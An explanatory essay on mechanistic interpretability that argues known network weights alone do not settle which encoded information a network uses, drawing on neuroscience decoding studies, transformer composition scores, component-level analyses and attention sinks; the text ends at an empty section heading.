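# Why known network weights do not settle which encoded information gets used

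## Encoded, readable, read and used

An artificial neural network is a function made of many small arithmetic steps. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for the words of a text, and turns them into other numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear rule. The values between input and output are the network's activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out every weight and record every activation, which nobody can do with a brain.

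Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, depends on that access. One of its basic questions is which of the information in a network's activations affects what the network does. The weights don't settle this question, even though they amount to a complete wiring diagram with the strength of every connection marked. Neuroscientists, who usually have no such diagram, ran into much of the difficulty first.

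### What a decoder finds

In neuroscience, a decoder is a statistical model that predicts something about a stimulus or an action from recorded neural activity. An experimenter might show a volunteer striped patterns at two orientations, record the brain's response on each trial, train a classifier on some trials and test it on the rest. If the classifier beats chance, the activity carries information about orientation. That is enough for engineers who build brain-controlled cursors and artificial limbs. Neuroscientists often go further and treat successful decoding as strong evidence that the pattern of activity represents the information, an inference that Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the "decoder's dictum". For a pattern to represent information in their sense, the brain must also use the pattern because of the information it carries.

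A decent argument supports the dictum. Most decoders are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the recorded activity and compare it with a threshold. A downstream neuron also computes roughly a weighted sum of its inputs. So if a linear decoder can extract a signal in one step, a neuron could too, and the information is at least in a convenient format.

Ritchie and colleagues object that this shows only that the brain could use the information. A linear classifier exploits any difference it can find between the conditions, which need not be the difference the brain uses. Their best evidence comes from regions that neuroscientists already understand. The primary visual cortex, V1, contains neurons tuned to orientation, and classifiers can recover orientation from brain scans of V1. Yet the scans are too coarse to resolve the columns of similarly tuned neurons in any straightforward way,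 and researchers still disagree about what the classifiers pick up. In one experiment, classifiers identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, even though V5/MT+ specialises in motion. Information can also be present when decoding fails. Classifiers could not identify whose face a macaque saw from scans of one face-selective region, although recordings from single neurons there showed that they strongly represent it.

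*Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* (2020) notes that a powerful enough decoder could classify images from retinal recordings, because the retina has information about the whole visual scene, even though classifying images is not what the retina is mainly for. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (2016) stresses that how much information is available depends on the decoding method. In the brain, the relevant method is the one used by the neurons that receive the signal.

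Linking the decoder to behaviour gives some evidence about which information the brain uses. In an experiment that Ritchie and colleagues discuss, Williams and colleagues had people discriminate shapes and could decode the shape's category from both early visual cortex and a later region, the lateral occipital cortex. Only the later region allowed decoding on correct trials but not on incorrect ones, which makes it the better candidate for driving the answer. This still isn't proof, because a region can carry information that correlates with whatever the brain uses elsewhere, and its contents will then predict behaviour without contributing to it.

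### One set of weights, two computations

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two macaques, A and F, to judge one visible feature of a display of coloured, moving dots and ignore another. On each trial, a cue indicated whether to report the prevailing direction of motion or the prevailing colour, and the monkey answered by moving its eyes to one of two targets. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers, depending on the cue. Both monkeys learned the task, and their choices depended strongly on the relevant feature and only weakly on the irrelevant one.

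Meanwhile, the researchers recorded from neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex involved in choosing eye movements. Single neurons there respond to a mix of things, so the team analysed all the recorded neurons together. They treated the neurons' activity at one moment as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. They then used regression to find the directions in which the point moved as motion, colour, context and the monkey's choice changed.

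A common hypothesis held that the brain filters out irrelevant sensory signals before they reach prefrontal cortex, but the recordings from monkey A were evidence against it. Irrelevant motion pushed the population's activity along the motion direction only somewhat less than relevant motion did. Strong motion on a colour trial even produced a larger push than medium motion on a motion trial, yet it had almost no effect on the monkey's choice, whereas the medium motion had a large effect. The strength of the encoded signal therefore could not explain its influence on choice. Monkey F gave the same result for motion, but its colour signal looked so much like its choice signal that the researchers could neither accept nor reject early filtering of colour. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, used a new method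 of analysis and also found both relevant and irrelevant sensory information in prefrontal cortex. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, saw a similar pattern in rats that had to judge either the location or the frequency of a train of sounds.

To find one way a signal could arrive almost undiminished yet make so little difference, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network, in which units feed back into each other so that activity at one moment shapes activity at the next. The network received a noisy motion signal, a noisy colour signal and a context signal that indicated which of the two was relevant. Its output was a single weighted sum over all its units. Training pushed this output towards +1 or −1 according to the relevant evidence, but didn't specify how the network should do this. The motion and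 colour signals entered at the same strength in both contexts. After training, the network used the same weights in both contexts but added up motion evidence in one and colour evidence in the other, and the irrelevant signal had no effect on its output.

With access to the whole network, the researchers computed the states where its activity would settle in each context with the motion and colour inputs switched off. These states lay roughly along a line, and the network's position on the line recorded the evidence so far. Close to the line, the network behaves approximately like a linear system: a small displacement *δ* changes at the rate *Jδ*, where the matrix *J* holds the local effects of the units on one another. A brief pulse of input *i* pushes the state off the line, and most of the displacement then dies away. The part that remains is determined by one direction *s*, the "selection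 vector", for which *sᵀJ* is close to zero. Because of this, *sᵀδ* stays nearly constant while the rest of the displacement decays, and the pulse's lasting effect on the position along the line is *s · i*, with *s* suitably scaled. In the motion context, *s* pointed strongly towards the motion input and lay at right angles to the colour input. In the colour context, the reverse was true.

Context affects this calculation through *J*. The weights are the same on every trial, but the units are nonlinear, so a unit's response to a small nudge depends on how active it already is. The context signal changes how active the units are, which changes *J* and with it *s*. A pulse of irrelevant motion at first moved the state along the line about as far as a pulse of relevant motion did, but the network's own dynamics then undid the movement. The initial overlap between the motion input and the line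 therefore did not predict whether the motion would have a lasting effect.

### What access to the weights adds

It is unsettled whether monkeys do it this way. In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) reanalysed the same recordings by fitting a small circuit to the activity and the behaviour together. Along the directions their method picked out, the irrelevant signals were suppressed in both monkeys. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted one family of models in which context changes the internal dynamics and another in which it changes the inputs, and the two explained the monkey data about equally well. Pagan and colleagues show mathematically that a network could solve such a task by any mixture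 of three mechanisms, and that ordinary training produces networks from only one corner of the possible range. A trained network is therefore rather weak evidence about the brain, but it does show that a network can use a signal on one trial and discard it on the next without any change to its weights.

In an artificial network, at least, researchers can test the rival descriptions. Langdon and Engel trained networks of 50 units on the monkeys' task and fitted a linear decoder for motion. It recovered motion just as strongly on colour trials, where motion was irrelevant. Then they pushed the network's activity along the decoder's direction, and the choices hardly changed. When they pushed along the motion direction from their own fitted circuit, the choices shifted. Both directions correlate with motion, so asking whether the network "suppresses irrelevant motion" has no answer until one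 says along which direction, and correlation can't pick out the direction that matters. (They also found the selection-vector dynamics in their networks, and take these to be a local description of the same suppression.)

The full table of connections had no obvious structure when the researchers looked at it by itself. They inferred an eight-node circuit from the network's activity and output during the task, then projected the weight matrix onto the circuit's directions. The result closely matched the inferred connections (a correlation of 0.89). When they weakened, in the weights, the connections through which the motion context inhibits colour, irrelevant colour began to affect the network's choices. Knowing the weights let the researchers confirm and weaken connections they had first identified from activity on real inputs.

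Biological wiring diagrams settle even less than network weights do. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, studied a millimetre-long worm whose synapses biologists have mapped. In 113 worms, they activated neurons in the head one at a time with light and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. They compared the responses with a simulation built from the anatomical map. Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to respond more, but overall agreement was poor, even after the researchers refitted the strength and sign of every mapped connection. Part of the explanation is that neurons also send chemical signals outside synapses. Stimulating a neuron called RID set off three types of neuron to which it has no direct synapse, and these responses shrank or vanished in mutant worms with a defect in releasing signalling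 molecules outside synapses. The map also doesn't show whether many connections excite or inhibit, how fast they act, or how experience or the animal's state has altered them. The simulation's own assumptions may account for some of the mismatch, but many directly wired pairs also failed to pass a signal in the measurements themselves.

An artificial network has no hidden chemistry of this kind. Its weights and architecture (the fixed plan of which operation follows which) specify everything about its computation except the input. In a deterministic network, the weights fix how each input is turned into an output, but which information gets used depends partly on the input.

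### Four levels

"The network has this information" can mean at least four things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

Information is *encoded* if it can be recovered from the network's activations, for example by a trained decoder. It is *readable* if it lies along a direction that the weights of some later component respond to. In the simplest case, the component begins by multiplying the activations by a matrix *W*, and information along a direction *d* is readable if *Wd* is not negligibly small. Information is *read* on a given input if changing its value within its normal range would change the component's output. It is *used* if it is read and the resulting change reaches the model's output.

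In a network small enough to check by hand, a signal can be encoded and readable without being read. Let *m* and *k* be two signals between 0 and 1, and let *c* be a context signal that is either 0 or 1. The first unit computes ReLU(*m* + *c* − 1) and the second computes ReLU(*k* − *c*), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the sum of the two units, which equals *m* when *c* is 1 and *k* when *c* is 0. A decoder with access to the input values recovers *m* perfectly in both cases, so *m* is always encoded. The weight from *m* to the first unit is always 1, so *m* is always readable. But the first unit reads *m* only when *c* is 1, because when *c* is 0 it outputs zero for every value of *m*.

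The words "within its normal range" matter because if an experimenter set *m* to 1.5 with *c* at 0, the first unit would switch on and *m* would appear to be read, though this never happens on ordinary inputs. Adding a third unit that subtracts the first unit's value back out of the output is enough to make the network read *m* in one context but never use it. Something similar happens in the recurrent network that Mante and colleagues trained. Irrelevant motion briefly disturbs other units, so those units read it, but the disturbance dies out before it can affect the final choice.

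Of the four levels, the weights alone determine only what is readable. What is encoded depends on the activations, which depend on the inputs. Whether information is read is specific to one component and one input. Whether it is used also depends on the whole route from that component to the output on that input, so use can't be determined from the weights without the inputs.

### The parts of a transformer

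Most work on this problem in artificial networks concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a transformer language model predicts the next token from those before it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the parts of a transformer in a way that suits questions about which information is read and used.

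At each token the model keeps a vector of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, called the *residual stream*. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

An *attention head* copies information from the stream at one token to the stream at another. One pair of its weight matrices, the QK circuit, scores how well each earlier token matches the current one. The softmax function then turns these scores into proportions that add up to 1. Another pair, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to.

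An *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's stream vector by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, which are the layer's neurons. It then multiplies the results by a second matrix and adds the product to the stream.

*Normalisation* rescales the stream vector to a standard size before a layer processes it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of this step into the neighbouring weights, but the scaling factor varies with the input.

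A *feature* is a direction in activation space that stands for one interpretable property of the input, such as the text being in French. *Superposition* is the storage of more features than the space has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. Superposition is useful in transformers because many neurons write to the same residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one, and their outputs all have to share those dimensions.

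*Ablation* means removing a component, a feature or a connection and measuring what changes. It is the most direct test of use for the inputs tested.

Because the stream only adds up what the layers write to it, multiplying the matrix through which an early layer writes by the matrix through which a later layer reads gives a *virtual weight* between two layers that have no direct connection. This product is computed from the two weight matrices without any text, so it measures what the later layer could read from the earlier one. The same is true of composition scores, which condense such a product into a single number. Elhage and colleagues describe these products as giving the extent to which the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote, which is a little too strong in the terms defined above.

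## What weight-only scores compute

The formula for virtual weights follows from the residual stream being a sum. Suppose an early layer produces internal activations *a* and adds W_out *a* to the stream. When a later layer takes its input, the stream holds *x* = W_out *a* + *z*, where *z* is everything else in the sum. The later layer starts by multiplying *x* by its own input matrix:

W_in *x* = (W_in W_out) *a* + W_in *z*

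The brackets contain the virtual weights, which act on *a* as ordinary weights would if the two layers were adjacent. Elhage and colleagues note that few other architectures allow this, because most apply a nonlinear function somewhere along the main path. The virtual weights cover only the direct route. Layers in between may also respond to the early layer's output, and what they compute from it is included in *z*. Normalisation scales both terms by an amount that depends on the input.

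The product W_in W_out is also easier to interpret than either matrix alone. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix connected to it would change the entries of W_in and W_out but not the model's behavior. The rotation cancels in the product, so the product stays the same.

### Three routes between attention heads

A head has three input matrices (query, key and value), so an earlier head can affect it in three ways. At token *j*, the earlier head gives each token *k* a share *A*_jk of its attention and adds W_OV Σ_k *A*_jk *x*_k to the stream at *j*. Before the softmax, the later head scores token *j* against the current token *i* as *x*_iᵀ W_QK *x*_j, where W_QK combines the query matrix (applied to token *i*) with the key matrix (applied to token *j*).

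In *K-composition*, the earlier head has added something to the candidate token, which changes how well it matches the current token. Substituting the earlier head's output for *x*_j gives *x*_iᵀ W_QK W_OV Σ_k *A*_jk *x*_k, so the weights of the connection are W_QK W_OV. In *Q-composition*, the earlier head has changed the current token and therefore which candidates match it, and the product is W_QKᵀ W_OV. In *V-composition*, the later head copies what the earlier one wrote, and the product is the later head's W_OV times the earlier head's W_OV. Q- and K-composition affect where the later head attends, while V-composition chains two movements of information into one, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head.

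All three routes involve the attention shares *A*, which depend on the text. A composition score keeps the matrix product and drops *A*.

### The composition score

GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI on which researchers often try out interpretability methods, has 144 heads. They form 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and each pair has three products with 768 rows and 768 columns. Nobody can inspect all of that by eye, so Elhage and colleagues reduce each product to one number. For K-composition it is

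‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK belongs to the later head and W_OV to the earlier one. The scores for the other two routes have the same form, with the matching product on top.

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If *x* is a random vector whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then ‖*M*‖² is the average squared length of *Mx*. The numerator therefore measures how much signal would get through both matrices if the stream pointed in every direction equally often. Dividing by the separate norms removes overall scale, so doubling all of one head's weights does not change the score, which lies between 0 and 1.

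The formula includes no inputs, but in effect it assumes that they are spread evenly over all directions, which describes a trained model poorly. Elhage and colleagues found that even the tokens' starting vectors mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions.

Two unrelated matrices overlap a little by chance, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. For randomly oriented matrices, the mean squared score is 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions in the stream, so a typical chance score in GPT-2 small is about 0.036. Scores can also be low when two heads overlap completely. If two heads share all 64 of their directions, with equal strength in each, the later head reads everything the earlier one writes, but the score is only 1/√64, or 0.125. The score approaches 1 only when a single direction dominates both heads.

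The norm is also the same for *M* and −*M*, so a high K-composition score doesn't show whether the later head attends to tokens carrying the earlier head's signal or avoids them.

### A strong connection that carries nothing

A small example shows how far the score can be from what a connection carries. Take an earlier head with

W_OV = 3*u*₁*r*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*r*₂ᵀ

where all the vectors have length 1, *u*₁ is at right angles to *u*₂, and *r*₁ is at right angles to *r*₂. The head triples whatever it finds along *r*₁ and writes it along *u*₁. It copies whatever it finds along *r*₂ to *u*₂ at the same strength. The norm of W_OV is √(9 + 1) = √10.

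The example also has two later heads, A and B. Head A has W_QK = *q**u*₁ᵀ, where *q* is another vector of length 1, so its keys respond only to *u*₁. Head B has W_QK = *q**u*₂ᵀ, so its keys respond only to *u*₂. Both matrices have norm 1. For head A, the product W_QK W_OV is 3*q**r*₁ᵀ, with norm 3, so the score is 3/√10, or about 0.95. For head B, the product is *q**r*₂ᵀ, with norm 1, so the score is 1/√10, or about 0.32.

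What each head receives also depends on the stream at the tokens the earlier head attends to. If the stream has a component *a*₁ along *r*₁ and *a*₂ along *r*₂, head A receives 3*a*₁ and head B receives *a*₂. If *a*₁ is zero for all of the model's inputs, head A's connection carries nothing despite its score of 0.95, and head B's carries everything the earlier head passes on.

The mismatch also occurs in less extreme cases. Head B receives the larger signal whenever *a*₁ is less than a third the size of *a*₂. If *a*₁ is large but has the same value on every input, head A receives a strong signal that carries no information. Both directions are readable in all of these cases, and you can't tell from the weights which case applies.

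### The two-layer result and its correction

Elhage and colleagues used the score on a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. They reported that only K-composition was significant, and only between one first-layer head and some of the second-layer heads. The first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token. Those second-layer heads are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They can do this using the first-layer head's output, which in effect labels each token with its predecessor, by finding a label that matches the current token.

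The researchers used the score to decide where to look, but they needed other evidence for the mechanism. One check used the eigenvalues of the combined matrices, which keep the sign that the norm discards. Roughly speaking, positive eigenvalues mean that a token draws attention to places labelled with that same token. The induction heads' eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive, as the explanation required, which a high score does not guarantee.

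They measured V-composition with an ablation. They recorded every head's attention pattern, then ran the model again with the patterns fixed and the heads' outputs removed from the stream. Each further run put back the outputs saved from the run before, which let in paths through one head, then two, and so on. The drop in prediction error from one run to the next shows how much the longer paths contribute. Paths through two heads contributed little. Because the attention patterns stayed fixed, the test does not measure Q- or K-composition.

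After publication, the team found that the diagram of composition scores was wrong. To speed up calculations, a library they had written moved a matrix from one end of a product to the other. This preserves the nonzero eigenvalues but can change the Frobenius norm. They had meant to compute the norm of W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V, but one of the products the code used was W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ.

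Reducing both heads to a single direction each shows the difference. The earlier head reads *r* and writes *u*, and the later head's key responds to *u* while its query responds to *q*. The intended product is *q**u*ᵀ*u**r*ᵀ, whose norm is 1 whatever *q* and *r* are. The shifted product is (*u*ᵀ*u*)(*r*ᵀ*q*), which is large only if *r* and *q* point in the same or opposite directions. So the code measured whether the earlier head copies the kind of information that the later head's query is built from. An induction head needs this match because it compares the current token with a copied token. The faulty score therefore responded strongly to induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

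The corrected diagram still shows the K-composition with the previous-token head. It also shows more composition elsewhere, mainly from a head that attends to the last several tokens and feeds two of the induction heads. The claim that only one first-layer head mattered therefore no longer holds, but the ablation result does, because it never relied on the score. Both formulas use the same four matrices and no data, but they gave different results for the same model because they measure different relationships between the heads. Judging whether a weight-only score is right about "communication" requires first specifying which relationship it should measure.

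### Splitting a head into components

A useful score has to take into account how strongly a later head responds to an earlier head's output, because counting the dimensions it responds to barely distinguishes one pair of heads from another. Suppose the score were the share of the earlier head's output dimensions that the later head responds to, from 0 if it ignores everything the earlier head can write to 1 if it ignores nothing. In GPT-2 small, each head writes into 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and each input matrix of a later head ignores 704. A 64-dimensional space and a 704-dimensional one, oriented at random, have only the zero vector in common, so almost every pair of heads would score 1.

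The usual tool for this is the singular value decomposition. It expresses any matrix as a sum of components *suv*ᵀ, each of which reads one direction *v* and writes one direction *u* with strength *s*, the singular value. The W_OV in the example above is already in this form, with strengths 3 and 1. One fix for the composition score replaces its denominator with the largest value the numerator could reach, given the two matrices' singular values. Two heads that share all their directions, in the same order of strength, then score 1 regardless of how many directions they share.

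Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, went further and scored the components one at a time. They worked with a circuit in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had already mapped through experiments. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should continue a text such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Duplicate-token heads detect that John has appeared twice, inhibition heads pass on a signal to avoid him, and a mover head copies the remaining name to the output. Merullo and colleagues therefore knew which heads interact, but when they computed the ordinary composition scores, the interacting pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones.

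Scoring single components showed the connections much more clearly. Head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6), an inhibition head, has 64 components, and one of them scored five standard deviations above the average for its connection to mover head 9.9. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant component each, and a duplicate-token head had two.

The whole-matrix score missed them because its square is an average of the squared component scores, weighted by *s*². A component with a modest singular value barely moves this average, even if it matches the later head perfectly. When a component is scored alone, *s* appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so weak components count as much as strong ones. In the example with heads A and B, the *u*₂ component alone scores 1 with head B, compared with 0.32 for the whole matrix.

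Merullo and colleagues then deleted components and measured inhibition, defined as the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Deleting the single highest-scoring component from an inhibition head's weights usually cut inhibition by 7–14%, although head 7.3 had little effect on its own. They also tried keeping only one component per inhibition head. Average inhibition fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the highest-scoring components, and to 0.04 when they kept the ones with the largest singular values. The directions in which these heads write most strongly, which get the most weight in the whole-matrix score, were thus nearly irrelevant to the task.

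They could also steer the model by hand. Setting a head's output to a chosen point along its key component made the mover head favour either the first name or the second, whatever the names were. When they swapped the signal in these components between pairs of nearly identical prompts, the model's preference for the correct name shrank by 97.5% on average, and its answer flipped in 35% of cases. This is good evidence that the model uses these components on IOI prompts. But it comes from the interventions, and the researchers knew which heads to examine because Wang and colleagues had already run experiments on the same task.

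### Overlap without strength

The projection kernel, the measure in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026), ignores strength. It compares the 64-dimensional space that one head writes into with the 64-dimensional space that another head's query, key or value matrix responds to. It finds the best-aligned pair of directions, one from each space, then the next best pair at right angles to those, and so on, and adds up the squared cosines of the 64 angles between paired directions. The total is 0 if the spaces are at right angles and 64 if they coincide. In the example above, heads A and B have the same overlap of exactly one dimension.

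They object to the composition score partly because it depends on how the weights are written. A standard clean-up of GPT-2's weights changes the scores substantially without changing the model's predictions. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can therefore produce different rankings of the model's connections.

To compare the measures, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and checked how well the top-ranked pairs identified the 36 heads with known roles in the IOI task. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one would score roughly 0.25, the share of heads with a known role. The composition score averaged 0.265, barely above chance, and the projection kernel averaged 0.395. The projection kernel also did better in two other small models. For value connections in GPT-2 small, however, two other similarity measures did clearly better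 than the projection kernel. It also gave low values to some connections that Wang and colleagues had established by experiment, such as those from duplicate-token heads to the keys of an inhibition head.

Across all pairs, the projection kernel and the composition score largely agree, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations drop to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of that drop is a statistical artefact of selecting pairs that score high on either measure. But researchers mostly look at the highest-scoring pairs, so the choice of score largely determines which connections they find.

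These numbers measure agreement with published labels for one task, and Yamagiwa and colleagues ran no new interventions on the connections. A high-scoring pair of unlabelled heads counts as a mistake in this comparison even if the model uses it for something else.

### Scores checked against effects

A connection that the model uses can have a low score. Merullo and colleagues looked at K-composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, a known pair, and found that no component stood out. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) argues that a head which tests whether two tokens are identical should need most or all of its singular directions, because tokens differ in so many ways. If induction works like this, the signal is spread thinly over many components, which may be why none stood out. Component scores also require a single fixed W_QK,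 which many newer models lack because they rotate queries and keys by amounts that depend on token position.

A component can also score high but have little effect on the prompts being studied. When Merullo and colleagues searched all the earlier heads for components that connect to the mover head, the strongest belonged to head 8.3, which had no known role in the IOI circuit. Deleting that component reduced inhibition on IOI prompts by less than 0.01. The mover head's attention did shift when they artificially set head 8.3's output to large values along the component's direction. So the mover head could read the information, but the values it normally takes on these prompts made almost no difference.

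They then looked for texts where the component might matter. In ordinary documents, head 8.3 often attends to words that could plausibly come next. After a sentence like "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gave about 35% of its attention to the noun if the noun suited the verb and about 5% if it didn't. Pushing the stream along the component's direction raised the mover head's attention to the word head 8.3 had attended to, but only from 9% to 12% on average, and not in every example. The component may help the model copy relevant words, though Merullo and colleagues do not claim this.

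Even a connection that is active on a task may not be specific to it. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranks connections between GPT-2 small's heads on 100 IOI prompts. Including the first layer brings two duplicate-token heads to the top of the rankings on nearly every prompt. But these heads write to the residual stream at every position, and the same pattern appears on control prompts in which no name repeats, so their high rank is not evidence that the model uses them to detect the repeated name.

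More recent work tends to use the weights to propose connections and experiments to choose between them. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) treats Q-, K- and V-composition as candidate routes through a two-layer model and ablates them to find which ones the model relies on. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) reverses the order, first using interventions to identify a subspace that affects the answer, then using the weights to find which heads respond to it. These heads were in the later layers, in agreement with the earlier interventions. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) takes candidate directions from the singular vectors of W_QK, then works out which of them caused a head to attend from one particular token to another. It repeats the second step for each prompt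 and pair of tokens, because the same head can rely on different directions in different texts.

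## How context decides what attention heads read

A head's output depends on both its weights and its attention shares, but composition scores leave out the shares. Researchers usually call these shares "attention weights", but they are activations that the head computes afresh for every text.

At the current token *i*, a head gives each token *j* up to and including *i* the score *s*_ij = *x*_iᵀ W_QK *x*_j, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares:

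*A*_ij = exp(*s*_ij) / Σ_k exp(*s*_ik)

The head's output is then Σ_j *A*_ij W_OV *x*_j.

W_QK and W_OV are the same for every text, and the attention score for a pair of tokens depends only on the residual stream vectors at those two tokens. The share of attention a token receives also depends on every other token's score, because the softmax divides by a sum over all of them.

Suppose an attention head compares the current token with an earlier one and gives the earlier token a score of 4, while the only other token it can read scores 0. The earlier token's share of the attention is e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁰), or 0.98. If the other token scores 8 instead, that share drops to e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁸), or 0.02. The weights, the two tokens being compared and their score of 4 are the same in both cases, yet the head copies about 55 times as much from the earlier token in the first case. Many low-scoring tokens can have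 a similar effect. Against 1,000 tokens that each score 0, a token that scores 4 gets a share of only 0.05. Only the differences between scores matter, so 9 against 5 gives the same shares as 4 against 0.

A small change *δ* to the earlier token's vector shows what this means for reading. Leaving normalisation aside, the head's output changes by

*A*_ij W_OV [*δ* + (*x*_iᵀ W_QK *δ*)(*x*_j − *x̄*)]

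where *x̄* is the average of all the tokens' vectors, weighted by their shares. The first term in the brackets is the change in what the head copies, and the second comes from the change in where it attends. Both carry the factor *A*_ij, so the head barely responds to small changes in a token it ignores, however strongly its weights respond to the direction of the change. A larger change could raise the token's score enough to attract attention. Information in an ignored token therefore goes unread if only the OV circuit responds to it. The head can still read information that the QK circuit responds to, provided that some values in its normal range would win the token a larger share.

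### Induction heads with nothing to copy

The K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head is a fixed product of weights, so it is present for every text. But it only makes a difference where the current token has occurred before. Elhage and colleagues report that otherwise an induction head attends to the first token of the text and does nothing.

Softmax can produce this switch with fixed weights. Suppose the first token always scores 5, a token whose label matches the current token scores 10, and all other tokens score 0. With 20 other tokens and no match, the first token gets 88% of the attention. If one of the 20 matches, that token gets 99%, and the first token's share falls below 1%.

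A head that attends to the first token does almost nothing, because it copies very little from that token. The value vector W_V *x*_j, which the head extracts from a token before applying its output matrix, tends to be small at these resting positions. Because raw attention shares misrepresent what a head moves, Elhage and colleagues plotted the shares multiplied by the length of this vector.

Even a large value vector at the first token may carry no information. Tokens in these models cannot attend to later ones, so the residual stream at the first token does not depend on the rest of the text. If every text begins with the same special token, the head copies the same vector from it in every text.

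### Active and dormant heads

Resting positions are also common in heads other than induction heads. A head's attention shares must add up to 1, so its attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. An *attention sink* is a token that attracts a large share of attention despite having little meaning. It is usually the first token, but it can also be a full stop or another delimiter.

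Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, produced sinks in a one-layer transformer with a single head. They trained it on artificial text in which each character usually depended only on the one before it, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. After a trigger character (*t*, *e* or a space), the text instead repeated the character before the trigger. The MLP layer learned the ordinary transitions and the head learned the copying. On triggers, the head attended to the preceding character; otherwise, it attended to the start token, which had the smallest value vector in the sequence. Zeroing the attention layer's output made predictions after triggers worse than random guesses but did not affect other predictions. The researchers call a head *active* on tokens where it contributes substantially to the residual stream and *dormant* where it contributes little.

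Their analysis of training suggests how the sink arises. If the start token has a small value vector, attending to it does little harm, so training raises its attention score. Once the token attracts a lot of attention, anything the head copies from it interferes with predictions, so training shrinks its value vector further. When they replaced softmax with ReLU, which doesn't force the attention shares to add up to 1, the model still learned the task but developed no sink.

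*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) later analyzed a similar task, in which a head should act only after a trigger. It proves that any one-layer softmax model whose error approaches zero must put nearly all its attention on a fixed sink token wherever there is no trigger. For deeper models, it proves only that at least one layer must do so at some non-trigger position. A model with ReLU attention can solve the task perfectly without a sink.

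Large models have heads that switch in the same way. Guo and colleagues describe head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta. It attended mostly to the sink on Wikipedia text, but to other tokens on computer code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero raised the model's prediction error substantially on the code and hardly at all on Wikipedia. They picked this head because what makes it switch is easy to describe, but they report that many others also switch between contexts.

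The condition can also be very narrow. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined a first-layer head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the start token otherwise. In their example, the apostrophe had the largest value vector and the start token the smallest. They also found strong attention sinks in about 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B.

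Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much tokens mix. They derive an upper bound on how far a small change to one token can affect the final vector at another. The bound multiplies the attention shares along each path between the two tokens and adds up the results. Shares near zero therefore keep a path's contribution small even if every weight matrix on it is large. The derivation treats the shares as fixed, so it doesn't cover changes that redirect attention.

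Researchers changed one word of a text, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. When they removed the start token, the change spread much further and the heads' attention became more diffuse. Removing one token with no content of its own changed how much the heads read from all the other tokens, even though the weights stayed the same.

### Counting inactive heads

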